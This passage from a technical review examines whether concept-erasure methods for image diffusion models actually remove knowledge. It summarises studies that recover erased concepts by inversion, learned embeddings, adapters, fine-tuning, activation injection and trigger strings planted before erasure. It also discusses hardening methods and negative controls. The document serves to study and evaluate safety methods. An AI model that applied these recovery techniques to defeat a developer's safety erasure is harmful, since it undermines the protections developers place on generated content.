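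AdvUnlearn's row is a useful baseline for the others. AdvUnlearn usually trains only the text encoder, so the denoiser in that row is presumably the original one, with all its knowledge of churches and Van Gogh. At most, the edit could have changed how the encoder represents an empty prompt. The high success rate is therefore expected, and it shows roughly how well TINA+ does when nothing has been removed from the denoiser, about 92% for churches and 68% for Van Gogh.

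By that standard, the weaker results on style mostly reflect the limits of the test. Inversion might still lose some of the brushwork, or the classifier might not recognise it among 129 possible styles. ESD's 90% for churches is as good as an untouched denoiser's result.

STEREO is a partial exception. Its rates are well below AdvUnlearn's for all five concepts in the study: churches, Van Gogh, garbage trucks, parachutes and tench, a fish. With only 50 pictures per concept, the difference between 78% and 92% is seven pictures, but a gap in the same direction across all five concepts is probably real. STEREO may have weakened the denoiser's knowledge somewhat, or just made its null prediction harder to invert.

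The result also holds for PixArt, an image model built on a transformer instead of the U-Net that Stable Diffusion uses. After Xiang and colleagues used ESD to erase parachutes from PixArt, ordinary prompts produced no parachutes, but TINA+ recovered them from 42 of 50 pictures.

### How inversion compares with learned embeddings

Xiang and colleagues also compared TINA+ with textual inversion. On ESD models, textual inversion succeeded 40% of the time for the tench and 8% for Van Gogh, while TINA+ succeeded 64% and 60% of the time. On STEREO models, the success rates for the tench and Van Gogh were 2% and 4% with textual inversion, and 66% and 46% with TINA+.

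Xiang and colleagues' 8% is suspiciously low, and they may have used a weaker search. Lu and colleagues had success rates of 65.9% and 31.8% against the two forms of ESD, though these are averages over 13 concepts and so aren't directly comparable. The STEREO figures are easier to believe, since other teams also found that learned embeddings rarely worked against it.

Xiang and colleagues also examined the activations inside the ESD models. The starting latents that TINA+ found for four objects looked like unstructured noise, and a church's latent was hard to tell from a parachute's. But when the team fed these latents to the erased models, the activations deep in the denoiser formed a separate cluster for each object. They consider this consistent with the models still having internal representations of the concepts.

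Each object had its own erased model, and the team ran each latent through the model for its object. The four clusters are therefore weaker evidence than they look, because they could partly reflect differences between four separately trained models. A more convincing test would run all the latents through one model and check whether the clusters remained.

### What the starting latent contains

This kind of inversion achieves little as an attack by itself, because the user must already have a picture of a church and gets much the same picture back. It is more useful as the first step of an editing tool, or as a test of what knowledge an erased model retains.

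The starting latent is a problem for the second purpose because it can hold a great deal of information. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the latent of a 512 by 512 pixel picture has 16,384 numbers, as does the starting noise, while a learned embedding has only 768. The search computed the latent from a picture of a church, and although the latent doesn't look like one, Weng and colleagues say that an inverted latent preserves information about the concept. Each picture also has more than one such latent, since *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, 2025) found many that led to an erased concept.

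In principle, a sampler that can run backwards will give a starting latent for any picture, including one of something the model was never trained on. Inversion therefore gives the model a code for one particular picture, and success may show only that the model can decode it. The 89.5% for churches can't be interpreted without running the same test, as a control, on a model that was never trained on pictures of churches.

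## Adapters and fine-tuning

Learned vectors and inverted noise make a model generate churches again without changing its weights. Anyone who has downloaded a model can also train it further. ESD and UCE build their block into the weights, so further training can change the block itself.

People often fine-tune downloaded models, usually to teach them a particular pet, product or drawing style. An erased concept may return when someone fine-tunes the model on pictures of it, or by accident when they fine-tune it on something else. It may also return without further training if someone planted a hidden link to it before the erasure.

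### What an adapter changes

Much of this training produces a small adapter instead of a whole new model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes a layer's weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

If $W$ is an $m \times n$ matrix, then $B$ is $m \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. One of the larger key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns a text vector of 768 numbers into 1,280 numbers, so it has 983,040 weights. At rank 4, $B$ has 5,120 weights and $A$ has 3,072, for a total of 8,192, which is 1/120 of the number in $W$.

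This is more than enough to undo a small closed-form edit. Subtracting the identity from UCE's factor $M$ gives

$$M - I = \Big(\sum_E (c_i^* - c_i)\,c_i^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_E c_ic_i^\top + \lambda_1\sum_P c_jc_j^\top + \lambda_2 I\Big)^{-1},$$

and the rank of this product is at most the number of erased vectors. If UCE erases a single vector, an adapter of rank one can cancel the edit exactly, with 2,048 numbers for the matrix above. That adapter would hold no information about what churches look like, because it only reverses the substitution of one text vector for another. Calculating it takes the original weights, but training might find something similar without them.

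Adapters can add knowledge too. People use them to teach a model styles and characters it has never seen, and the image-prompt adapters described earlier bring in weights trained on millions of pictures. If a model draws churches after someone erases that concept and then attaches an adapter, the knowledge of churches could come from either the model or the adapter.

### Erasers that come off

Some erasure methods, such as SPM and Receler, are themselves adapters. These two leave the original weights unchanged, so deleting the added parts restores the original model completely, without example pictures or training.

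If an eraser is a plain LoRA, a developer can make it harder to remove by adding $BA$ to $W$ and publishing only the sum, which leaves no separate module to delete. But an eraser that remains a separate module protects only while it is attached, so it suits a company that runs the model on its own servers much better than one that publishes the weights.

### Retraining on pictures of the concept

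In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) retrained models to see whether erased concepts would return. They used ESD and UCE to erase ten objects and five painters' styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. One of their two tests used DreamBooth, a method that ties a rare token to a subject shown in a few reference pictures. DreamBooth also trains on generic pictures of a broader class so that the model can still generate that class.

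A classifier recognised the ten objects in 74.9% of the unedited model's pictures. Fine-tuning with 500 steps of DreamBooth raised the rate from 0.5% to 47.0% for the model edited with ESD, and from 11.2% to 58.3% for the one edited with UCE. Restoring one object took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The paper doesn't state how many reference pictures each run used.

Liu and Zhang conclude that the erased models kept most of their representations of the concepts. That may be right, but DreamBooth is designed to teach a model new subjects, such as somebody's own dog, from a handful of photographs. Perhaps 500 steps of DreamBooth could also teach churches to a model that had never been trained on them, in which case the quick return wouldn't show what the erased model had kept. Liu and Zhang didn't test DreamBooth on such a model.

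The results for styles show that the pictures used for retraining can contribute a great deal. The average CLIP similarity between generated pictures and style descriptions was 0.219 for the original model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after DreamBooth. For Caravaggio, it rose from 0.226 in the original model to 0.971 after DreamBooth. A model can't recover more of a style than it had, so most of that rise must come from the retraining pictures or from a problem with the measurement. Retraining can also weaken a concept further. UCE had erased golf balls poorly, leaving a recognition rate of 68.5%, and DreamBooth reduced it to 15.0%.

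The second test reversed ESD's training, so that the concept's name again pulled the model towards the concept. After about 200 steps, the rate was 76.7% for ESD models, slightly above the original model's, and 48.8% for UCE models. The training target came from the difference between a model's predictions with and without the concept's name. The notation in the formula suggests that this was the original model, and an ESD model would hardly have worked, since its own difference points away from the concept. If so, the erased model was trained to imitate a model that could still generate churches, and the high rates are even weaker evidence of retained knowledge than DreamBooth's.

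The relearning standard requires a control model of the same design with no earlier exposure to the concept, trained on the same pictures for the same number of steps. For styles, the control could be a model trained without any art. Comparing how many steps each model needs to reach a given recognition rate would be best, because both may eventually reach the same rate. The test should also ask for churches unlike those in the training pictures, since a model that had only memorised five photographs could pass an easier test.

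A control model that never saw a church may still learn the concept quickly because it knows towers, stained glass and stone walls. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, attribute fast relearning partly to related concepts that erasure leaves in place. Fast relearning therefore indicates retained knowledge of churches only if a control that knows the related concepts, but not churches, takes longer.

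### Concepts that return after harmless training

If a model can draw an erased concept again after fine-tuning on pictures that don't show it, those pictures can't be the source of the concept. In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods with such pictures. In the test on objects, they erased automobiles, ships and birds together from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained the model for 1,000 steps on 40 pictures of other things, including trout, bees, roses and lobsters. They then prompted the model for the erased objects and measured how often CLIP recognised them in the generated pictures.

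The rate rose from 19% to 99% for ESD and from 0.2% to 99.5% for EraseDiff, another method that erases by training. It rose from 0% to 36% for SDD, which trains the prediction under the concept's name to match the null prediction. But the rate stayed at about 3% to 5% for MACE and 2% to 3% for UCE.

I find the ESD and EraseDiff results much more convincing than anything from deliberate retraining. Forty pictures of trout and roses can't teach a model what a ship looks like, so the knowledge must already have been in the erased models. The study also found that after the extra training, a prompt for an airplane could produce an automobile, a concept that had been erased. This happened for under 1% of about 2,000 prompts with every method.

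George, Dasaraju and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Unlearning*, trained erased models on related pictures instead. For golf balls, they trained each model on ten subjects in turn, including golf clubs, tennis balls and yoga mats, with 50 generated pictures per subject and eight passes through each set. They used negative prompts and a classifier to keep golf balls out of the pictures. For Van Gogh, the ten subjects were other styles, such as Impressionism and Cubism.

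The table gives the share of 100 test pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The original model scored 98% for each concept. SalUn retrains the weights that matter most for the concept.

| Method | Golf ball, before | Golf ball, after | Van Gogh, before | Van Gogh, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 0% | 54% | 8% | 44% |
| SalUn | 0% | 46% | 15% | 70% |
| UCE | 1% | 11% | 31% | 53% |
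| SPM | 29% | 53% | 73% | 75% |
| Concept Ablation | 63% | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| Receler | 0% | 4% | 0% | 13% |

SPM and Concept Ablation had mostly failed to erase Van Gogh, so their results provide little evidence about whether erased concepts return. The Van Gogh results are also harder to interpret than those of the trout experiment, because the model may well learn some of his brushwork from Impressionist pictures. In a separate test by George and colleagues, dogs came back completely with ESD, from 18% to 100%, but only from 0% to 5% with UCE.

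Receler resisted harmless training best, but anyone who fine-tunes a Receler model could fully restore its ability to generate golf balls by deleting its modules. Such resistance protects against accidentally restoring a concept, but it is a poor guide to whether someone could restore it on purpose.

### Why some edits last longer than others

Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation using a simplified denoiser, a single matrix $W$ that predicts the noise as $Wz_t$. In this model, erasing a concept means that $W$ produces no output along the directions that represent the concept. They prove that further training makes $W$ produce output along those directions again whenever the training gradients overlap with them.

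The gradient of the squared error is

$$\nabla_W L = 2\big(W\Sigma_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,I\big),$$

where $\Sigma_t$ describes how the noisy latents vary. Along the erased directions the first term is zero, so only the second remains, and it doesn't depend on the training pictures at all. It comes from the noise, which is present in every direction. If the new pictures contain nothing along the erased directions, the matrix learns to treat everything there as noise, and the sampler then removes it. So the proof shows that the erased weights won't stay where they are, but not that they will draw ships again.

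A simpler explanation seems more likely. The original weights came from training on an enormous dataset with the ordinary denoising objective. ESD changes them slightly, and fine-tuning then applies the same objective again, which may pull shared weights back towards their original values. *Erased but Recoverable* provides some evidence for this. After harmless training of erased models, the outputs of some attention heads (the parallel units within an attention layer) were closer to the original model's than those of other heads.

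Fine-tuning on captions about trout and roses may leave UCE's edit to "ship" mostly intact. When a caption contains text vectors $c_i$, one step of plain gradient descent changes a key or value matrix by a sum of terms $\delta_i c_i^\top$, where $\delta_i$ depends on the error. The matrix's response to "ship" then changes by $\sum_i \delta_i\,(c_i^\top c_{\text{ship}})$, so these captions affect it only to the extent that their vectors resemble the one for "ship". UCE's edit changes little besides that response. ESD, by contrast, changes weights that are used to generate every picture.

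If a concept returns after harmless training, that is strong evidence that the model kept it. Failure to return is hardly evidence either way. Concepts erased with UCE mostly stayed erased after harmless training, yet inversion recovered them from UCE models about 95% of the time.

### Links planted before the erasure

An attacker can also act before the developer erases anything. Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Not Forgotten*, consider someone who publishes a model in which a meaningless string of letters secretly produces a chosen concept. They ask whether the string still works after another party downloads the model and erases the concept in good faith.

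The team planted such links in four ways. One needed access only to the training data. Over 100,000 training steps, 1% of the examples paired pictures of the concept with captions containing the string. The other three ways altered the text encoder, the key and value matrices, and all the layers of the U-Net, respectively. The team then applied six erasure methods, including RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn.

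For objects, links planted throughout the U-Net produced the erased concept in 71.6% of cases on average and 94.4% at most. Poisoned training data reached at most 92.7%. Links confined to the text encoder or to cross-attention survived less reliably, probably because many erasure methods modify those parts.

These pictures appear without any further training of the string or the erased model, so they must come from what the erasure left in the weights. The planting may have added a little knowledge about the concept, but the original model could already draw these objects well. The experiment also helps explain why searching for alternative inputs isn't enough. RECE and Receler start from the concept's name and look for vectors that behave like it, and a random string can lie far outside the region they cover.

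Developers take a greater risk when they erase concepts from weights a stranger published than from their own, and a test with ordinary or adversarial prompts would probably miss the link.

### Erasure built to resist fine-tuning

Developers can try to anticipate later training. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, argue that most methods make a model safe only at its current weights and ignore the nearby weights that fine-tuning might reach. Their method, ResAlign, adds a penalty for what comes back:

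$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) + \alpha R(\theta) + \beta\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big].$$

Here $L_{\text{harm}}$ is high when the model predicts unwanted pictures well, $R$ measures damage to everything else, and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ is the weights after simulated fine-tuning. Calculating how $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ depends on $\theta$ would normally mean tracking every training step. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that fine-tuning ends near where it began, which lets them use only the final weights. They vary the simulated data and training methods so that the protection doesn't depend on a particular dataset or method.

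*Erased but Recoverable* tests ResAlign and introduces a newer method, SHACE. SHACE identifies the 30 attention heads that change least during ordinary fine-tuning and freezes them while it erases the concept. The reasoning is that later training would restore these heads to their original behaviour, so an edit stored there wouldn't last.

The test erased the concept of guns from the models and then used DreamBooth to teach them a particular dog from four pictures. The table shows how often guns appeared in the models' images.

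| Method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Adversarial prompts, before | Adversarial prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 24% | 20% | 51% |
| UCE | 8% | 10% | 36% | 48% |
| SPM | 22% | 24% | 60% | 68% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 8% | 36% | 56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 6% | 10% | 16% |

ResAlign still resisted plain prompts well after DreamBooth fine-tuning on four pictures of a dog, but the success rate of adversarial prompts rose by 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning with LoRA instead changed neither rate. SHACE also held up well under two fine-tuning methods that were not used to choose its heads.

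The evidence that SHACE works is stronger than the evidence for why it works. With no heads frozen, the same training raised the rate of guns on plain prompts from 0% to 34%. Freezing 30 random heads kept the rate at 4%, as did freezing the 30 *least* stable ones. So freezing some heads clearly helped, but choosing the stable ones made no visible difference on plain prompts. Choosing the stable ones did give lower rates on adversarial prompts, though most of that advantage existed before the fine-tuning.

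Another approach trains a model further after erasure to make the erasure harder to undo. Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, record the denoiser's activations for things that look like the erased concept, such as pearls and eggs when the concept is golf balls. They then continue the erasure for 100 steps, using only weight changes at right angles to the main directions in those activations. The whole process takes about six minutes. They say this guarantees that later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure, but the algorithm constrains only the developer's own steps, and whoever trains the model next can change the weights in any direction.

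Hardening had mixed results. The tests used a ten-stage sequence like George and colleagues', and a concept counted as revived once a classifier recognised it in at least 30% of pictures and its CLIP score was close to the original model's. With ESD-u, hardening reduced the peak recognition rate for Van Gogh from 71.4% to 28.6%, which counts as complete protection only because it is just under the threshold. Golf balls still returned with ESD-u, but at the fourth stage instead of the first. With ESD-x, they returned at the fourth stage with or without hardening.

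Aladawi and colleagues attribute the ESD-x failure to visual knowledge that the edit did not change, so training only has to reconnect the word to it. This explanation fits what ESD-x changes. But to explain why Van Gogh never returned under ESD-x, they also say that reconnecting the word is difficult, and it is hard to see why this should be easy for one concept and difficult for the other.

These methods mainly address harmless training. *Erased but Recoverable* concedes that no existing edit to the weights, including SHACE, offers a general guarantee against someone who trains on the erased concept itself. Gao and colleagues tried to resist such training with meta-unlearning. While erasing a concept, their method simulates retraining on it and adjusts the weights to shrink the gradient that retraining would follow, so the first steps achieve little. It also makes that gradient oppose the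 gradient for related concepts, so that a model relearning churches, for example, would get worse at towers.

Meta-unlearning slowed relearning but did not stop it. Gao and colleagues applied it to six versions of existing erasure methods and retrained the models on explicit images. After 50 steps, the average rate of explicit output was 27% with ordinary erasure and 11% with meta-unlearning. After 300 steps, the rates were 40% and 29%. For cartoon characters and painting styles, the team gives no rates, only example pictures in which the concepts have not reappeared after 100 steps.

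Meta-unlearning also makes slow relearning harder to interpret. It deliberately makes the model a bad starting point for learning one concept, which is different from removing the model's knowledge of it. In principle, such a model could take longer to relearn churches than a model never trained on images of churches, and still be able to complete a half-drawn church.

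## Does a test recover knowledge or supply it?

An embedding learned from pictures of churches carries information about churches, and so does an inverted photograph of one or an adapter trained on such pictures. If a test supplies one of these and a church appears in the output, the model may have kept its knowledge of churches, or it may have lost that knowledge and just be good at turning detailed instructions into pictures.

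This objection doesn't matter much to a company that has promised its model won't draw a certain cartoon character, because the company has broken its promise if the character appears, wherever the details came from. But it is a serious objection to the claim that erasure leaves a model's knowledge in place.

Bayes' rule shows what a test needs in order to support that claim. Let $K$ mean that the erased model still knows the concept and $S$ that the test succeeds:

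$$\frac{P(K \mid S)}{P(\neg K \mid S)} = \frac{P(K)}{P(\neg K)} \times \frac{P(S \mid K)}{P(S \mid \neg K)}.$$

If a test succeeds 90% of the time on models that know the concept and 5% of the time on models that don't, a success multiplies the odds that the model still knows the concept by 18. If the test succeeds 85% of the time on models that don't know the concept, a success multiplies those odds by only 1.06. Most experiments on erasure measure success on erased models and on the original, but estimating the success rate without the knowledge requires a negative control, which is the same test on a model that can't know the concept.

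### Concepts missing from the training data

Pham and colleagues recognised in 2023 that if textual inversion could produce concepts a model had never learned, even filtering the training data might not keep those concepts out. To check, they trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using all ten digits for one model and every digit except zero for the other. Textual inversion worked much worse for zeros on the model trained without them.

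They also tested textual inversion on four film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A search of a large web collection of the kind used to train the model turned up many pictures of Sonic and Miles Morales, very few of Gwen Stacy, and none of Spider-Man 2099, whose film came out after the collection did. Textual inversion reproduced Sonic and Miles Morales much better than the other two.

Both results suggest that a learned vector depends on knowledge already in the model. But the evidence is example pictures without success rates, so it doesn't give us a value for $P(S \mid \neg K)$. The digit model is also a poor stand-in for a large image model. A network trained only on the other nine digits has little to build a zero from, whereas a Stable Diffusion model trained without pictures of churches would still have learned many related concepts. The film characters are a more realistic test,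 although some may be harder to draw than others.

Even much worse results can show partial success. A learned vector can probably specify a new member of a familiar category, such as Gal and colleagues' teapot, more easily than it can specify a new category.

### Pictures from an untrained network

Inversion did much worse on its negative control. Xiang and colleagues replaced the denoiser with a network of the same design but with random weights, which contained no knowledge of any picture. They inverted 50 Van Gogh pictures with an empty prompt and ran the sampler forwards again. A classifier recognised Van Gogh's style in 48% of the results. With 50 pictures of a celebrity, a face detector recognised the celebrity in 86% of the results.

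This can happen in a simplified case where the network always predicts zero noise. The second term of the backward step $z_t = a_t z_{t-1} + b_t\,\epsilon_\theta$ is then zero, so each step only multiplies the latent by $a_t$. In Stable Diffusion, the final "starting noise" is therefore the original picture's latent scaled to about 7% of its original values. Running the sampler forwards divides by the same numbers and restores the latent. The autoencoder, which erasure doesn't change, then decodes it into the picture, even though the network has contributed nothing.

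A faded picture is much too small to pass for noise. Xiang and colleagues use this to detect the problem, by measuring the squared length of the latent, which they call its energy. A latent noised in the normal way has an expected energy of

$$m_t = \bar\alpha_t\,\lVert z_0\rVert^2 + (1-\bar\alpha_t)\,D,$$

where $D$ is the number of values in the latent, 16,384 for Stable Diffusion 1.4. By the last step the expected energy is close to 16,384, with a standard deviation of about 181. The faded picture's energy would be below 100, or about 90 standard deviations too low. TINA+ penalises a latent whose energy falls more than ten standard deviations below the expected value. It also replaces the first tenth of the backward steps with ordinary added noise.

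The table shows how often each version of inversion appeared to succeed on the random network.

| Version of inversion | Van Gogh | A celebrity's face |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 86% |
| With error correction (TINA) | 60% | 88% |
| With error correction and a noised start | 28% | 60% |
| TINA+ | 0% | 0% |

Correcting inversion errors made false positives slightly more common, because a more accurate inversion also copies the picture more accurately. The noised start reduced the false positives, but only the energy penalty eliminated them.

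With zero successes on 50 pictures, the true false-positive rate is probably below 6%. TINA+ succeeded far more often than that on erased models, so the trick that produced false positives in standard inversion can't explain its results. However, a random network can't draw anything, while the objection concerns a model that can draw almost everything except churches. Such a model would probably produce latents of normal energy. On ordinary Stable Diffusion, the penalty never took effect. The zero on the random network therefore shows that TINA+ needs a trained denoiser, but not that the denoiser must have been trained on churches.

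The random network is a serious problem for results from plain inversion, including the rates above 90% that Weng and colleagues measured on ESD, UCE and Receler models. Their test with latents from the unedited model is less affected, because copying a faded picture only works if the same network runs in both directions. UCE's high rate in that test is therefore still good evidence that the edit barely changed the null prediction.

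### How likely the starting noise is

Rusanovsky and four co-authors tried another way to separate memory from decoding. They hypothesized that a model which had really forgotten churches would need very unusual starting noise to produce a good picture of one. They tested nine erasure methods and six concepts, using an accurate form of inversion with the pictures' captions as prompts.

To measure how unusual the noise was, they inverted one set of pictures that showed the erased concept and a reference set that didn't. They then compared the likelihoods of the resulting latents with those of random noise $\mathcal{N}$:

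$$d = \frac{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{erased concept}, \mathcal{N})}{\mathrm{EMD}(\text{reference pictures}, \mathcal{N})}.$$

The earth mover's distance (EMD) is the amount of shifting needed to turn one distribution into another. A value near 1 means that the erased concept's latents are about as normal as other latents. The highest value for any method and concept was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, while an example of successful forgetting in the paper has a value of 43. Many of the erased models scored close to the unedited one. The team concluded that the methods had not truly erased the concepts.

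The trouble is that the likelihood of a latent depends only on its length. For standard normal noise,

$$-\log p(z) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

so this test measures the same quantity that TINA+ constrains. A latent made entirely of zeros has the highest likelihood of all, yet the team found that it produced a poor picture. Any two latents of the same length are equally likely, whatever pictures they lead to. The chance of getting a church from random noise depends on how many latents lead to churches, and the likelihood of a single latent can't tell us that.

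The measure responds to what the model has learned, at least in an extreme case. The team shuffled small patches of a church picture and inverted the result with a model from which churches had been erased. The shuffled picture's latent had a negative log-likelihood of 23,890, compared with 23,050 for the intact church. Random noise averages about 23,250 with a standard deviation of about 90, which puts the shuffled picture roughly seven standard deviations above that average. The model also rebuilt it poorly. This counts against the idea that inversion works equally well on any image. But a model trained without churches would probably also invert an intact church much better than shuffled patches, because a church resembles other buildings.

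The team also found many latents for the same picture, which they present as a sign that erasing a concept is harder than it looks. To find each one, they started from an unrelated photograph, adjusted its autoencoder latent until it decoded to the target picture, and then inverted that latent through the denoiser. Much of the variety may therefore come from the autoencoder, which can decode many latents to nearly the same image.

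The paper's definition of memory includes anything a model can generate, whether it learned the concept in training or can construct it by generalising. On that definition, a decoder that can generate churches counts as remembering them. The measure therefore suits the fixed-weights standard, which concerns only whether some input still produces the concept, much better than it suits a claim about knowledge left over from training.

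### Teaching a style to a model that never learned art

The best available control for adapters comes from outside erasure research. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model needs to train on paintings before it can learn an artist's style. They trained a model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, on 9.11 million captioned photographs, after removing pictures whose captions or contents suggested art. They also trained its autoencoder from scratch and replaced CLIP with a text encoder trained only on text, since CLIP might have learned what paintings look like.

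The team then trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists on 9 to 50 paintings each, about 22 on average. People who compared the resulting images found them about as close to the artist's style as images from the same kind of adapter on Stable Diffusion 1.4. When Stable Diffusion was instead prompted with the artist's name, 76.2% preferred the adapted photograph model for style.

In a sample of 10,000 pictures that remained after filtering, 71 still contained art, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. None were paintings, which is consistent with up to about 2,700 paintings in the full collection of nine million pictures. Even that many would be unlikely to include much work by all 17 artists.

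So about 20 paintings and an adapter can teach a style to a model that had almost certainly never learned it. If retraining an erased model on pictures of a style brings the style back, that is no evidence that the model had kept it. This removes most of the support that Liu and Zhang's DreamBooth results for painters gave to their conclusion. It also makes the relearning standard look easy to meet for styles, because even a model trained without any art learns them so quickly. The result may not extend to objects, which have shapes and parts as well as surface appearance.

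Ren and colleagues got a result more encouraging for test design when they used StyleAligned, which transfers the style of a reference picture without training any weights. The average style similarity between the generated images and the artist's work was 0.47 on Stable Diffusion and 0.22 on Blank Canvas. Using a reference picture alone therefore revealed a difference between a model trained on art and one trained without it that a trained adapter had hidden.

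Blank Canvas would also make a good control for other tests of erased styles. If TINA+ or textual inversion recovered Van Gogh from it as often as from an erased model, we would know that the success came from decoding. Training it took 11,432 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4, so a well-funded laboratory should be able to train a similar model without images of a particular object.

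### Injecting directions from the original model

A test can also bypass the prompt by changing the denoiser's internal activations. Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* with SAE-Audit, a test built on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to represent each of a model's activations as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary.

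For cats, the team gave the original and erased models pairs of prompts that differed only in one word, such as "a photo of a cat on a busy city sidewalk" and the same scene with a dog. They chose three blocks of the denoiser where the original model responded strongly to the change, and trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model's activations in each. Then they looked for features that had distinguished cats from dogs in the original model but did so much less after erasure. They chose ten features per block and combined them into a direction $v$. While the erased model drew a new scene, they added this direction to its activations $h$:

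$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

The test added the same direction at every position in the picture and every denoising step. The control used a direction with the same values assigned to randomly chosen features.

Shi and colleagues tested six erasure methods on 13 concepts, which makes 78 combinations. In 11 of them, the method did not erase the concept often enough for a useful test. The table shows, for two methods, the share of test pictures in which a detector recognised the concept.

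| Concept | Original model | UCE, random features | UCE, concept features | ESD-u, concept features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100% | 0% | 76% | 10% |
| Bicycle | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Truck | 100% | 0% | 62% | 79% |
| Fire hydrant | 100% | 4% | 92% | 18% |
| Van Gogh | 68% | 0% | 15% | 0% |
| Monet | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Seurat | 84% | 0% | 78% | 55% |

Across all the methods, the concept returned in 26 of 28 combinations for objects and explicit content, but in only 14 of 39 for styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The team counted a concept as having returned only if there was a clear advantage over random features.

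Random features show that merely disturbing the activations isn't enough to produce the concept, but they don't answer the objection, because the direction for cats contains information about cats and the random direction doesn't. Shi and colleagues describe their test as measuring how the erased model responds to a direction taken from the original model, and they accept that the erased model might be synthesising the concept from that direction. In a further check, the direction could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. The injected values were also large. For all four objects in UCE models, the best $\alpha$ was 32, the highest the team tried, so the injected values were 32 times the original model's average difference between the paired prompts.

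Still, a direction that is the same everywhere can't specify where a cat should sit or how its legs should bend. The erased model has to supply those details for each new scene. When the team injected the direction for the right concept, the target appeared in 40% of pictures, compared with an average of 4% for the wrong concepts. Together, these points suggest that the UCE models still had most of what they needed to draw a cat, as we would expect from an edit confined to the text matrices. A convincing control would inject the cat direction into a model that had never trained on cats.

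The headline figures probably overstate how often recognisable concepts returned, because each is the better result from two ways of choosing the blocks, measured on the same test scenes. When the team fixed the method in advance and generated new scenes for cats in the UCE model, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 pictures, compared with none for random features. In another sample, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control.

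Some pictures showed cat fur without a cat, and others showed repeated bicycle frames instead of the person in the prompt. The pictures that seemed to recover Seurat's style mostly showed pointillism, the technique of painting in dots. When the team gave the classifier "a pointillist painting" as an alternative answer, the recovery rate for UCE fell from 78% to 22%. In a small trial on Flux, the concept returned in 11 of 48 pictures with the chosen features and 8 of 48 with random ones, which is no real difference.

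The failures for Van Gogh and Monet are equally hard to interpret. A simpler direction, the average difference in activations with no feature selection, brought back some of both painters' brushwork. The styles may therefore still be in the erased models, but spread over too many features for a selection of 30 to capture.

An unplanned result came from a variant of the experiment in which the team passed the UCE model's activations through the sparse autoencoders and back without injecting anything. Cats appeared in 16% to 34% of pictures. The autoencoders were trained only on the original model, so they may have pulled the activations back towards that model's values. Either the autoencoders supplied some information about cats, or the edit was so fragile that a slight disturbance in the right direction could undo it.

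### Ranking the tests

The tests differ greatly in how much knowledge they supply. The table orders them roughly from least to most and gives the closest thing to a negative control for each.

| Test | What it supplies about the concept | Result of the nearest control |
|---|---|---|
| Training on unrelated pictures | Nothing | None needed |
| Added noise | Nothing except the choice of the best attempt | Repeated attempts without noise not reported |
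| Prompts made of existing tokens | At most about 16 bits per token | No close control |
| Learned embedding | 768 numbers fitted to example pictures | Works much worse on concepts missing from training |
| Injected direction | Up to 3,840 numbers from the original model | Random features and wrong concepts mostly fail |
| Outside classifier | A correction to the latent at every step | Mostly fails after gradient ascent |
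| Partly denoised latent | The rough layout of one picture | Mostly fails after gradient ascent |
| Inversion | 16,384 numbers computed from one picture | Standard inversion works on a random network, TINA+ doesn't |
| Adapter trained on the concept | Thousands or millions of weights fitted to examples | Works on a model trained without art |

The number of values is only a rough guide, since most of them may be unrelated to the concept. It also matters whether the output contains anything the input did not. A learned embedding can produce churches in new settings, with details that no example picture contained, whereas inversion is only meant to reproduce the picture it started from.

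Some of the earlier conclusions don't depend on these tests. Edits confined to the text encoder can't have removed anything from the denoiser, and UCE leaves nearly all of the denoiser unchanged.

For ESD, the strongest evidence is that erased objects came back after training on unrelated pictures. Braun and colleagues also found strong evidence using strings they planted before erasure.

Comparisons between methods are also still valid, provided the same test was used for each. Textual inversion worked far better on UCE models than on models trained with gradient ascent. That difference would be surprising if the example pictures alone supplied the concept, although the general damage from gradient ascent explains some of it.

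The case for added noise has weakened. Lu and colleagues argue formally that noise can bring back an erased concept with a probability above zero, but that probability could be tiny. Their argument also assumes that the erased model's predictions still contain weak signals of the concept at some latents, so it can't be evidence that they do. When Shi and colleagues ran a noise-based test with one attempt per picture, it succeeded only 4% of the time on average, which supports the suspicion that much of the earlier success came from keeping the best of six attempts.

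A better control would matter most for STEREO. Learned embeddings rarely recover a concept after STEREO is applied, while TINA+ usually does. If TINA+ did equally well on a model trained without churches, the embeddings would be the better guide, and STEREO might have removed much of the knowledge. If TINA+ failed on that model, STEREO would have stopped text prompts from producing churches but left much of the knowledge intact.

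## Removing a concept from the denoiser or the training data

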